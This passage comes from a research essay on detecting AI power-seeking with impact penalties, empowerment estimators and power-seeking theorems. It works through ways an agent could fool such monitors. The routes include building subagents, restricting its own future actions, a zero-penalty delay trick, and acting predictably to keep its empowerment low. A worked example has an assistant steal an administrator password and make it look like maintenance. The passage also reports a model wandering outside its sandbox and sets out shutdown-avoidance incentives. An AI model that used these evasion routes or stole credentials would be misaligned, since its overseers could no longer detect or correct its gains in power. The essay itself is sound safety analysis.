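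Armstrong describes this as a change from limiting what the agent *could* do to limiting what the pair *do*. This weaker limit can be easy to satisfy. If the red button gives a reward only when a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns, the second robot can pause there for one extra turn and move on. The first robot couldn't do the same without a penalty, because its attainable value is calculated as if it would try to collect the reward. An overseer using a proxy goal may therefore detect power when somebody uses it for that goal, but not when an agent acquires it and uses it for something else.

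### Restricting one's own future actions

Using a subagent is only one way to exploit a more general weakness. Attainable value depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can change the measurement by restricting its own future actions. In the gridworld, the robot could disable its ability to turn while walking. It could then go down the short corridor itself, past the red button, without becoming able to press it. Armstrong compares this with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens but not steer towards them. The machine in Turner's survival example is another self-imposed restriction.

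On the company network, such a restriction could make a theft look like routine security maintenance. As before, the assistant's attainable value for running the archive job rises from 5.9 to 8.1 when the administrator password appears in a readable file. The assistant then starts a script that copies the password, deletes the file, uses the administrator's account for the assistant's real task and accepts no further instructions. To run the archive job, the assistant must again send requests to the IT department, so the value returns to 5.9. An overseer watching this number would see the same rise and fall if an administrator had noticed the file and removed it.

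Software agents have ordinary reasons to hand work to scripts and other programs, and those programs may end up with abilities that the agent itself doesn't have. This can happen without the agent intending to avoid detection, but a penalty adds a reason to prefer such arrangements.

### Larger sets of goals

Armstrong concedes that his examples use a single proxy goal and that a large set would impose many more constraints. The agent would have to keep its attainable value steady for every goal at once, and the subagent might have to make up for the resources used to build it. He gives three reasons to expect a capable agent to manage this anyway. He had found workable programs himself, at least for simple cases. A real agent would have far more available actions than a robot on a grid. It also wouldn't need to eliminate the penalty, since any useful activity would probably incur some, and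 the subagent only has to reduce it.

He also describes an extreme version that deals with all the goals together. The subagent locks the original agent in a box and promises to carry out its orders in certain circumstances that both know will never arise. By adjusting what it promises for each proxy goal, the subagent can set the agent's attainable values as it likes. To do this, the subagent must know the proxy goals or work them out.

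The agent and subagent are still limited in what they actually achieve on every goal in the set, but this limit is loose when the rewards are random. Suppose the agent could originally reach n states, each with its own random reward, and the subagent brings about a new state and keeps the world there. On a given proxy goal, the chance that the new state's reward exceeds all n old rewards is 1/(n + 1). In a game with billions of states, even a thousand random rewards would probably leave the subagent free to settle in any state it chose.

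The limit would be much tighter if a proxy goal rewarded what the agent is trying to do. The agent's success would then count towards the measurement, and the agent could not hide that success through any arrangement with a subagent without giving it up.

### Using the agent's own goal as the proxy

In 2020 Turner proposed a repair that replaces the arbitrary proxy goals with the agent's assigned reward R, because agents usually gain power in order to do better at their own goals. The agent earns R but incurs a penalty when its attainable value for R, V∗, increases. An agent that kept V∗ low would also limit the reward it could collect, which defeats the purpose of building it. Because the penalty only subtracts from R, a low V∗ also limits what the agent could get under the penalised objective.

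Turner then made three changes to the formula.

The first change was to ignore immediate reward. Q-values include the reward for the current step, so the original version penalizes the agent for receiving ordinary reward as well as for gaining power. Turner instead compared the attainable values of the next states. This lets the agent collect any amount of reward in a single step without penalty. Evan Hubinger pointed out to him that this is safe only if greedily pursuing immediate reward is safe.

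The second change was to the scale, which divides the penalty. AUP uses the attainable value of doing nothing, which grows as the agent gets stronger and makes later gains look small. Turner thinks later gains are often more dangerous. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the best possible score by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. He therefore divided by the attainable value the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step.

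Finally, he counted only increases. Mild plans often reduce an agent's prospects, for example by using up an opportunity that comes only once, and there is no reason to discourage that when the purpose is to limit power. The resulting penalty for taking action a in state s is

λ · max( E[V∗(next state) after a] − E[V∗(next state) after doing nothing], 0 ) / ( V∗(s) − Q∗(s, do nothing) ).

#### The off-switch check

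Turner tested the repaired penalty on the off-switch level from the AUP experiments. With the original penalty and a one-step comparison, the agent disabled the switch and completed its task whenever the penalty weight λ was 1 or less. With the repaired penalty, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less, so the repair restrained the agent at much lower weights.

It is less clear that the formula was responding to a gain in power. Suppose the company assistant's own goal is to keep the archive job running. The table shows the penalties, with λ = 1, for three things it might do. Two involve taking a password, and the third is the ordinary work of starting the job.

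| Version of the own-goal penalty | Take the password from a file that would have stayed | Take the password just before somebody deletes the file | Start the job with the password in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Q∗, divided by the value of doing nothing | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Repaired formula | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The original scaling at least gives a higher figure when the assistant takes an opportunity about to disappear. The repaired formula gives the same figure for all three. When rewards depend only on the state, its denominator is γ times the largest increase available at that moment, so any action that is best for R gets a penalty of λ/γ. The formula measures the fraction of the available improvement that the agent takes, but not the size of that improvement.

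This may be enough to make a training penalty work, because an agent penalized for every optimal step has a reason to act less single-mindedly. Turner attributes the result on the off-switch level to the penalty for following the best policy on the way to the goal. If an agent loses about λ on each of eight steps and earns a reward of 1, the penalties cancel the reward at λ = 0.125, so the threshold may reflect little more than the length of the walk. But the rescaled figure is useless for a detector, because it can't distinguish theft from ordinary competent work.

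Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He considered a version of the penalty with a constant scale, in a world where nothing changes unless the agent acts. If no action is worse than doing nothing, this version effectively penalizes the agent for being in states that are good for R, in proportion to how good they are. Shah compared this to satisficing, in which an agent settles for a result that is good enough, and thought this version had lost the main appeal of using the original proxy goals to measure power.

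It is also hard to say precisely what counts as gaining power. Turner gives the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, buy another factory, or switch to a steel that produces fewer defects. Each of these would make the manager better able to produce paperclips, but only some look like gaining power.

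Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, objected that the new penalty no longer prevents side effects. Her example is an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, but not from letting a virus escape, if the escape did not improve its ability to design more. She also noted that the penalty had been tested experimentally only on the off-switch level. Turner replied that the proposal was meant for systems so capable that they would cause harm mainly by gaining power. He agreed that it was unsuitable for environments like SafeLife.

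### The delay that costs nothing

A subagent can defeat the repaired formula as well. Armstrong showed this in correspondence with Turner, who credits a reader called Ofer with noticing the problem first. Suppose that the agent can build a subagent in N turns, that the subagent will then pursue R, and that this is close to the best plan for R. The agent makes the subagent's program depend on when it is finished:

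- If the agent finishes it on turn N, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn and then starts pursuing R.
- If the agent finishes it on turn N + 1, the subagent starts pursuing R immediately.

The subagent starts work at the same time whether the agent keeps building or pauses for a turn. So at each stage of construction, building leaves the agent no better placed to achieve R than pausing would, and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing for ever, which also has no penalty, while the subagent pursues R without restriction.

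This construction exploits the baseline, the part of the formula Turner had left unchanged, whereas the survival machine exploited the choice of goal. When Armstrong argued that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can always redefine V∗, Turner said he basically agreed. He wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so, but he didn't have one.

Turner observed that critics had often declared AUP doomed over a design choice that turned out to be fixable, and he didn't think this one remaining problem was strong evidence against the approach. Armstrong replied that people kept proposing impact measures and he kept finding ways to break them. At the end of the series in which he made the proposal, Turner gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman systems, penalising gains on the agent's own goal is better than penalising gains on other goals. He gave a 25% chance that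 there is a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe.

An alarm could avoid the delay trick by recording V∗ for R over time instead of comparing each step with inaction. But a well-informed agent's attainable value already includes everything that its best plan will acquire. As it carries out the plan, the expected value rises by a factor of at most 1/γ per step, and only because the rewards are getting closer. With the discount factor of 0.996 from the gridworld experiments, that is a rise of at most 0.4% per step. Shah pointed out more generally that an optimal agent in a predictable world is never more able to achieve its goal than it expected to be. Turner agreed that such an agent "always had" the power in a sense, and said this made him more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of not gaining power. Arbitrary proxy goals are somewhat better in this respect, because the agent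 isn't following the best plan for them, so the value it could attain for them can change as it pursues something else.

### Knowing what the agent is pursuing

Proxy goals were attractive for detection because overseers didn't need to know what the agent was after. Turner's repair gives up that advantage. This isn't a problem in his formal setting, where the designers write down R and the agent maximises it, but trained systems need not work like that. In an opening scenario of his thesis, Turner describes agents that are rewarded for completing tasks but come to pursue other objectives, such as staying active and gaining resources, that happened to accompany good performance in training. The designers fail to notice because they can't see inside large neural networks.

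If an agent is pursuing some other goal, R is one more proxy goal. The agent could avoid getting better at the task its designers assigned while getting much better at achieving its own goal, as in the survival example. Overseers would then be measuring attainable value for a goal the agent has no particular reason to care about. The repair is therefore least reliable when the agent's goals have diverged from the ones it was given, which is also when gains in power would be most worrying.

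Turner has since added his warning against confusing reward functions with goals to this proposal too. The warning hardly affects arbitrary proxy goals, but the own-goal version assumes that the agent is trying to maximise R. In his later view, a reward signal is often more like a learning rate set separately for each piece of training data. It strengthens or weakens the computations that produced a behaviour, and the resulting system won't necessarily have reward as its goal.

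In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said he was pessimistic about impact penalties partly because they don't address the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers specified. He also doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about the properties people want from such a system.

To use the repair as a detector, overseers would need an independent way to find out what the agent is pursuing, such as examining its internal workings or studying its behaviour in many situations. They would also need to describe that goal precisely enough to calculate attainable values for it.

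## The case for measuring power without chosen goals

Overseers who can't find out what an agent is pursuing, and don't trust an arbitrary set of goals, could instead measure its *empowerment*, or influence over its own future. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. People also prefer being rich to poor, and free to imprisoned, whatever they plan to do next. Empowerment is meant to quantify this general preparedness. The same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, so an overseer wouldn't have to guess what form an agent's resources will take.

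### Empowerment in bits

The calculation uses *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For an action A and a later situation S′,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later situation, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action.

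Suppose the company's assistant can either read the password file or do nothing, and an observer checks one step later whether the assistant has the password. If the assistant picks between the two actions with equal probability, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the result. Learning the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between the action and the result is one bit. If the file is empty, both actions lead to the same result and the mutual information is zero.

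The mutual information depends on how often the assistant takes each action. Empowerment, as originally defined, is the highest mutual information that any choice of frequencies would give, which engineers call the *channel capacity*. It describes what the agent could do. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information calculated from how often the agent actually takes each action.

| Result of reading the file | How often the assistant reads it | Capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
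|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the password | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Always gets the password | Nine times in ten | 1 | 0.47 |
| Always gets the password | Every time | 1 | 0 |
| Gets the password nine times in ten | Half the time | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never gets the password | Half the time | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the assistant takes the password at every opportunity, yet its effective empowerment is zero because its action is certain in advance and observing it provides no information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an agent pursuing a given goal by a fixed rule generates no information of this kind.

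Salge and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible outcome, capacity equals the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach. Doubling that number always adds one bit, whether it goes from one to two or from a thousand to two thousand, whereas POWER barely increases in the second case.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two versions with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that maximises capacity climbs to the top, where the most routes are open to it. A robot that maximises effective empowerment goes down the hill by many different routes. Someone worried about accumulated power would want to detect the first robot. But measuring capacity requires a search over everything an agent could do, while measuring effective empowerment requires only a record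 of what it did. Ji and colleagues know of no work that maximises capacity at scale in large, continuous environments.

### From influence to average reward

An agent's influence over its future might have nothing to do with its ability to achieve goals. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved the first formal link between the two. They were designing AI assistants that increase a person's effective empowerment, and wanted to know when this would help the person get what they want. Their theorem can be rearranged as

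average reward ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment),

where e is about 2.718 and the average runs over goals and starting states. The number β describes how strongly the person favours better actions over worse ones. The theorem assumes that rewards follow a uniform distribution, which favours no state over another, that the person can reach any state given enough time, and that the horizon is long.

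Under these conditions, an agent with high effective empowerment must do well on average across all goals, and nobody has to choose specific goals to test. This average resembles POWER, except that it uses the reward the agent actually collects instead of the most that any policy could collect.

The theorem gives limited support to a detector because it sets only a minimum. A high score implies ability, but an agent with a low score may still be strong. An overseer would worry more about missing a strong agent than about wrongly flagging a weak one. The minimum also shrinks as β grows, so the guarantee is weakest for the agents that choose best. The assistant that always takes the password is an extreme case.

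The assumption about rewards matters too. Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for capacity. With a finite number of states, capacity sets a minimum on how well an agent can adapt to an unknown goal, provided the distribution of goals has no preferred direction. If the distribution favors some directions, a highly empowered state may give the agent no advantage in adapting. In continuous environments, capacity can grow without limit while the advantage stays arbitrarily small.

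### Estimating empowerment from text

For a language-model agent, the situations are web pages or tool outputs, and the same situation can appear in countless wordings. Simply counting how often each action leads to each text therefore doesn't work. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built an estimator that works from recorded runs:

1. For each step, the researchers take the agent's observation, its action, and an observation from a random number of steps later.
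2. A pretrained language model converts these texts into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of one situation end up close together.
3. Neural networks learn to pick out the real later observation from a batch of others. They do this once with only the current observation to go on, and once with the action as well.
4. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action helped to predict what came later. The average over all steps is the agent's effective empowerment.

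For a single action, the quantity that this procedure estimates is

log₂ [ P(later situation | present situation, action) / P(later situation | present situation) ].

If only one action leads to a given outcome, the ratio is one divided by the probability that the agent takes that action. An action the agent takes half the time scores one bit, and one it takes 99 times in 100 scores 0.014 bits. The score therefore measures how far an action changed the course this agent would usually have followed.

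Song and colleagues first tested the estimator on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The estimates and the direct calculations had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent walled in by boxes scored low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored higher still. When the researchers had a language model reword every observation in the gridworld, the typical error was 0.30 bits for direct counting and 0.05 for the estimator. In an appendix, however, rewording the Tower of Hanoi observations lowered the estimated average from 0.22 bits to 0.03, when the true figure was about 0.30.

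The score also depends on the agent's skill. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment in the gridworld dropped from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the available moves were the same. On three of the four sites in WebArena, a set of copied websites for testing agents, empowerment rose with task performance, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shop where tasks involved reasoning about prices, the two were unrelated. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

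### The login study

Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimator could detect when an agent gains access to something. Agents normally start logged in to WebArena's shop administration site. The researchers removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. The access was authorised, since WebArena's standard instructions give the address of that page and the tasks required logging in.

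GPT-4o, a model from 2024, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. It failed in all 20 runs without memory, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs. Averaged by run, GPT-4o's valid credential entries scored 0.268 bits and its invalid ones −0.094, a difference too large to be chance. The estimator had no information that passwords matter, and the agent got no reward for logging in. This is the best evidence that overseers could notice a gain in access without listing it in advance.

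The breakdown is less tidy. These are averages over individual entries instead of runs:

| What GPT-4o typed | Number of entries | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

Only the difference for passwords was statistically significant. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent types the username first, and a correct username doesn't give access without the correct password. But if that were the reason, valid usernames shouldn't have scored twice as high as valid passwords, as they did. An invalid username, which gives the agent no access, scored almost as high as a valid password.

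The negative scores are estimation errors, because true effective empowerment can't fall below zero. According to Song and colleagues, the estimator's bias can depend on the observation and the action, so bias may account for part of the gap between two kinds of action. An overseer also couldn't treat zero as a natural threshold.

The study compared login attempts only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a successful login would stand out from everything else an agent does. In the ordinary version of the site, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits over all its actions, more than it scored for valid credentials. The two figures come from different runs and may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that an alarm sensitive enough to catch a login would also go off during routine work.

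### High scores without success

The estimator gave misleading results when Song and colleagues ran three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which agents use software tools. In the airline part, scores rose with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits), as did performance. In the retail part, where the models passed only 3 to 7% of tasks, smaller models scored higher, so an overseer relying on the score would have been most suspicious of the least capable agent. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. Each command determined which message came back, so the agents had real influence over what they would see next, but that influence was useless to them.

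The other striking case is from WebArena's copy of Reddit, where the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did badly at its tasks but had about as high a power score as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test environment for outside websites. It made 130 visits to the real Reddit and 41 to Reddit's help pages, and it opened 49 blank pages, which suggests confusion more than power-seeking. Song and colleagues say this wandering "artificially inflates" the score, though elsewhere they call it genuine control that was irrelevant to the task.

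The model's wandering outside its sandbox is a nuisance when measuring competence, but an overseer watching for expansion would very much want to know about it. Proxy goals about pages inside the sandbox could easily have missed it. The score alone wouldn't have revealed it either, because models that left less than half as often had similar scores. The score looked odd only when compared with the model's poor results, and the researchers found the reason by checking which addresses the model had visited. A simple log of web addresses would have been a better way to detect the wandering.

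### How designers describe actions and situations

The error messages are a modern example of an older objection. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues dismiss empowerment as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", meaning the way designers divide what an agent can do into separate actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had considered penalising empowerment, so that a cleaning robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, but gave two examples to show why this wouldn't quite work. A button that cuts off power to a million houses provides at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. And if somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum even if nothing else changes, because the notes record every choice.

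The same thing can happen on the company network. If the assistant can write any of 1,024 different messages in a log, its one-step empowerment is 10 bits. Adding an action that shuts down every server raises this to only 10.0014 bits. An administrator password would raise empowerment more if it were measured over a longer period, because the password leads to many further situations. Empowerment therefore reflects new options better than it reflects how much a single option matters.

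The length of that period is another choice that affects the result. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment goes up and down forever, depending on whether the number of steps is even or odd. They also show two states with equal empowerment, even though only one lets the agent separately control an earlier and a later outcome. They suggest that measuring influence over the whole path, instead of only its end point, might fix such cases.

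Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do measure the whole path, but empowerment can still be higher when the influence is useless. In their example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. One interface lets the person flip any one of seven irrelevant switches, or none, at each step. With eight choices at each of three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but can't achieve any of the goals. Another interface lets the person achieve whichever goal they have, but provides only 3.7 bits. They also simulated 50,000 random states in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that irrelevant influence couldn't arise. Even then, the rank correlation between empowerment and a quantity that rises with goal-based power was only 0.58.

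### Gains and losses compared with proxy goals

The main practical advantage of effective empowerment is that overseers can estimate it from records of behaviour, whereas attainable values are hard to learn in a complicated environment. For WebArena, training the estimator added only about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs. Overseers also avoid the risk of choosing an insensitive goal, which happened in SafeLife when the agent's own task served as the proxy.

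The two measures also respond at different times. Attainable value rises as soon as a password becomes readable, whereas effective empowerment responds only when the agent uses the password. Effective empowerment therefore gives a later warning, but raises fewer alarms about opportunities the agent never takes. Because it depends on what the agent does, it is also easy to evade. An agent can keep its score low just by being predictable, without knowing any proxy goals or building elaborate machinery. Overseers could partly prevent this by pooling records from many agents, so that a theft one agent commits every time would still stand out against what the others do in the same situation.

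Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment misses an agent's indirect influence over the beliefs, decisions and actions of other agents. Their estimator also uses only what the agent later observes, so if the assistant starts a script on another machine and never looks at the results, the script's work adds nothing to the assistant's score. Empowerment therefore shares the weakness that subagents exploit in attainable value, and exploiting it here requires even less planning.

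Measuring power without goals still requires deciding which differences between situations matter, and so does using random rewards. In the example with the switches, a person can reach 64 different settings within three steps, so the best of 64 uniform random rewards would average 0.98. The useful interface offers only five situations, including the starting one, so the best of five would average 0.83. Random proxy goals would therefore favour the useless switches, just as empowerment does. Only goals chosen for their importance would favour the useful interface, and choosing them means drawing up the list of goals that empowerment does without.

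## Do most goals gain from the same resources?

Arbitrary proxy goals can detect a resource only if the resource helps with arbitrary goals. Researchers usually call this idea *instrumental convergence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that such things are useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, makes the same distinction about power, according to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*.

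A detector needs only the claim that the same resources are useful for most goals, not the claim that AI systems will pursue them. If the company's assistant holds the administrator password, it can do more than before, and its attainable values should rise whether or not it wants to use the password. Most of the dispute is about pursuit, because most of the people involved want to forecast whether AI systems will try to take power from humans. Some objections that would be serious for that forecast therefore don't affect a detector.

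### Counting permuted goals

The best-known formal argument comes from Turner and colleagues, in the paper that defined POWER. Suppose the assistant faces this choice:

- Accept shutdown → it stays off for good.
- Stay on → it settles into running the archive job for good, or into running backups for good.

A goal can assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three end states in six ways, using each reward once.

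| Off | Archive job | Backups | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Accept shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Accept shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Swapping the rewards for "off" and "archive job" turns any row where shutdown is better into a row where staying on is better. Different rows never turn into the same row, so at least as many rows favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any starting goal, at least half of the permuted versions favour the larger choice or are indifferent. This holds even if somebody wrote the starting goal specifically to reward shutdown. The main condition is that the larger choice contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling some states would turn everything the smaller choice offers into something the larger one offers.

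In the table, the share is two thirds because "off" can also swap with "backups". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves the general rule. If the larger choice contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted versions favour the larger choice or are indifferent. That is at least three quarters for three copies and at least 500/501 for 500 copies.

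They also show that the agent doesn't have to choose optimally. The same fractions hold for an agent that accepts any option above some threshold, one that merely picks better options more often, and even one that tries to get as little reward as possible. It is enough that changing the rewards can redirect the agent's choice. This makes the theorem much more useful for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't help a detector, because attainable value doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

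### From preferring a choice to gaining from a resource

The theorem compares two branches of a fork, whereas a detector compares an agent's prospects with and without a resource. Suppose a resource adds m new end states to the n that the agent could already reach, and takes none away. The agent's prospects don't get worse on any goal, but they improve only on goals for which the end state with the highest reward is one of the new ones. If the rewards are all different and assigned at random, that is a fraction m/(n + m) of goals. An assistant that goes from one end state to four improves its prospects on three quarters of goals, while one that goes from 97 to 100 improves them on only 3%. Most goals therefore gain only if the resource more than doubles the number of end states the agent can reach.

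A rise in POWER also doesn't guarantee that most goals benefit, because POWER is an average and a large benefit to a minority of goals can raise it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leaves three long-run destinations open, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. For uniform random rewards and a very patient agent, the first action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. Yet the first action is better for only a third of random goals. For the rest, the best destination is one of the two shared ones, which the second action reaches more directly.

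### Where the assumptions fail for resources

Turner and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can see everything and knows the effects of its actions. Their theorem also requires the symmetry between the two choices, a condition they admit is hard to satisfy. A second version of the theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Even then, irregular randomness in the environment can break the match between one set of futures and another.

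Shutdown fits these conditions well because it is a single state with no way out, and the futures available after almost any other action include a copy of it. Resources fit them badly. Suppose the assistant can have either a larger budget or a second server. The budget can buy some things the server can't provide, and the server finishes some jobs sooner, so relabelling the states would not make one option's futures a subset of the other's.

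The choice of whether to acquire a resource is also rarely irreversible. An assistant that doesn't rent a server today can usually rent one tomorrow, and can cancel it afterwards. Such easily reversed steps barely change a far-sighted agent's POWER or its attainable values. The extension of the theorem to resources is therefore only a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expect that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

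### Which objections affect a detector

Thorstad argues that a forecast of catastrophe depends on the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This is much stronger than claiming that power is useful to agents or that they would pursue it to an ordinary degree. He finds no adequate argument for the stronger claim, formal or informal.

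The informal argument is that developers will probably build agents with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that most errors would be harmless, as when an agent slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, and that language models already understand that instructions have moral limits. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it might infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do during a long task. This dispute doesn't matter for a detector, because an assistant that has every password in the company is powerful even if its values are excellent.

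He makes three objections to the theorems, and they affect a detector to very different degrees.

One is that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown, and it takes further argument to show that agents would disempower humanity. Gallow, whom he cites, finds that agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering people could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is also a problem for a detector, because if the proof covers off-switches but not budgets and servers, it gives an overseer little reason to expect proxy goals to respond to the latter.

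Another objection is that a permutation of an agent's values may not be a realistic alternative. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values produces a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The objection is a strong criticism of forecasts, but it doesn't apply to a detector if the overseer draws the rewards at random, because every permutation is then equally likely.

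The most damaging objection to a detector is what Thorstad calls the Dreamland Problem. Designers replace the "off" state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If agents really would go in, designers can easily neutralise them. If agents would instead notice that the dream states are much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to their behaviour from the start.

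Dreamland poses the same problem as the useless switches. Suppose it has 98 states and the rest of the world offers two end states. A random reward has a 98% chance of putting its best state in Dreamland. The best reward available averages 0.99 inside Dreamland and 0.67 outside, so an assistant that had locked itself in there to count sheep would appear to have gained a lot of power. This would happen even if the assistant were sophisticated enough to see through the trick, because the random rewards belong to the overseer and treat every state as different.

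### A model of resource use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. The universe in their model consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, so resources have no value in themselves.

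In this model, extra resources can't make a goal harder to achieve, because the agent can leave them unused. They help only if the best plan includes an action that requires them. Tarsney reasons similarly about survival and information, since an agent that stays on can still do nothing, and one that learns something can still ignore it. This supports the claim that extra resources help the goals that were short of them and hurt none, which is weaker than the claim that "resources help with almost everything".

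Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove theorems about what they call a cheap lunch, a course of action that returns everything it uses and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without those resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the benefit elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

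Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this unsurprising and compares it to his own lack of concern for the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. He adds that designers could simply give a large weight to the region where people live. Both points are about what an agent will choose to do with its opportunities, so they don't refute the result about the value of resources.

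#### When a goal has had enough

The Bit Universe, a toy version of the model, shows how a goal can stop benefiting from extra resources. Each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. An agent that wants as many 1s as possible will burn all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to convert.

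Suppose a proxy goal counts the 1s in a region that starts with five 1s and three 0s. Without outside energy, the agent can burn one 0 for the energy to convert another into a 1, so the highest value it can reach is six. Outside energy changes that maximum as follows.

| Units of outside energy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most 1s the agent can reach | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

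After the second unit, the agent could collect energy indefinitely without changing the reading. For a goal about a region that contains only Xs, even the first unit wouldn't change it. A proxy goal can register open-ended acquisition only if more resources can keep improving how well the agent can achieve it, and many ordinary goals aren't like that.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside its environment, so the model represents self-preservation and computing power only crudely. The model can include other agents only if the agent can predict their responses. On a company network, a resource may have effects beyond the actions it makes possible. For example, a large unexplained balance may bring in auditors before the assistant can get rid of it, which would lower some attainable values.

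#### Goals that gain nothing, and resources that help only a few

Exceptions are easy to construct. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward of 1 for the starting position and 0 for everywhere else. The best policy is to stay put, so being able to reach the rest of the temple doesn't help. Extra resources also don't help an agent that is rewarded for being switched off if it can already switch itself off. In both cases, the agent can already achieve its goal completely, as with the notes file goal in the company example.

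Other goals have room for improvement but need different resources. In the same game, Turner and Tadepalli imagine a learning algorithm that can explore only a few rooms, with a reward for each item the agent holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and the agent must leave it to get a sword. An agent that stays in the first room must value keys above swords, and swapping the two values would make it leave. Access to the other rooms helps with goals that involve what is in them. Similarly, a password for one archive server helps with goals that involve the archive and with little else. On a network where the assistant can't buy anything, a bigger budget would raise the attainable value only for goals about the budget itself, even though money seems more general because people can exchange it for so many things.

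### Different goals want different kinds of power

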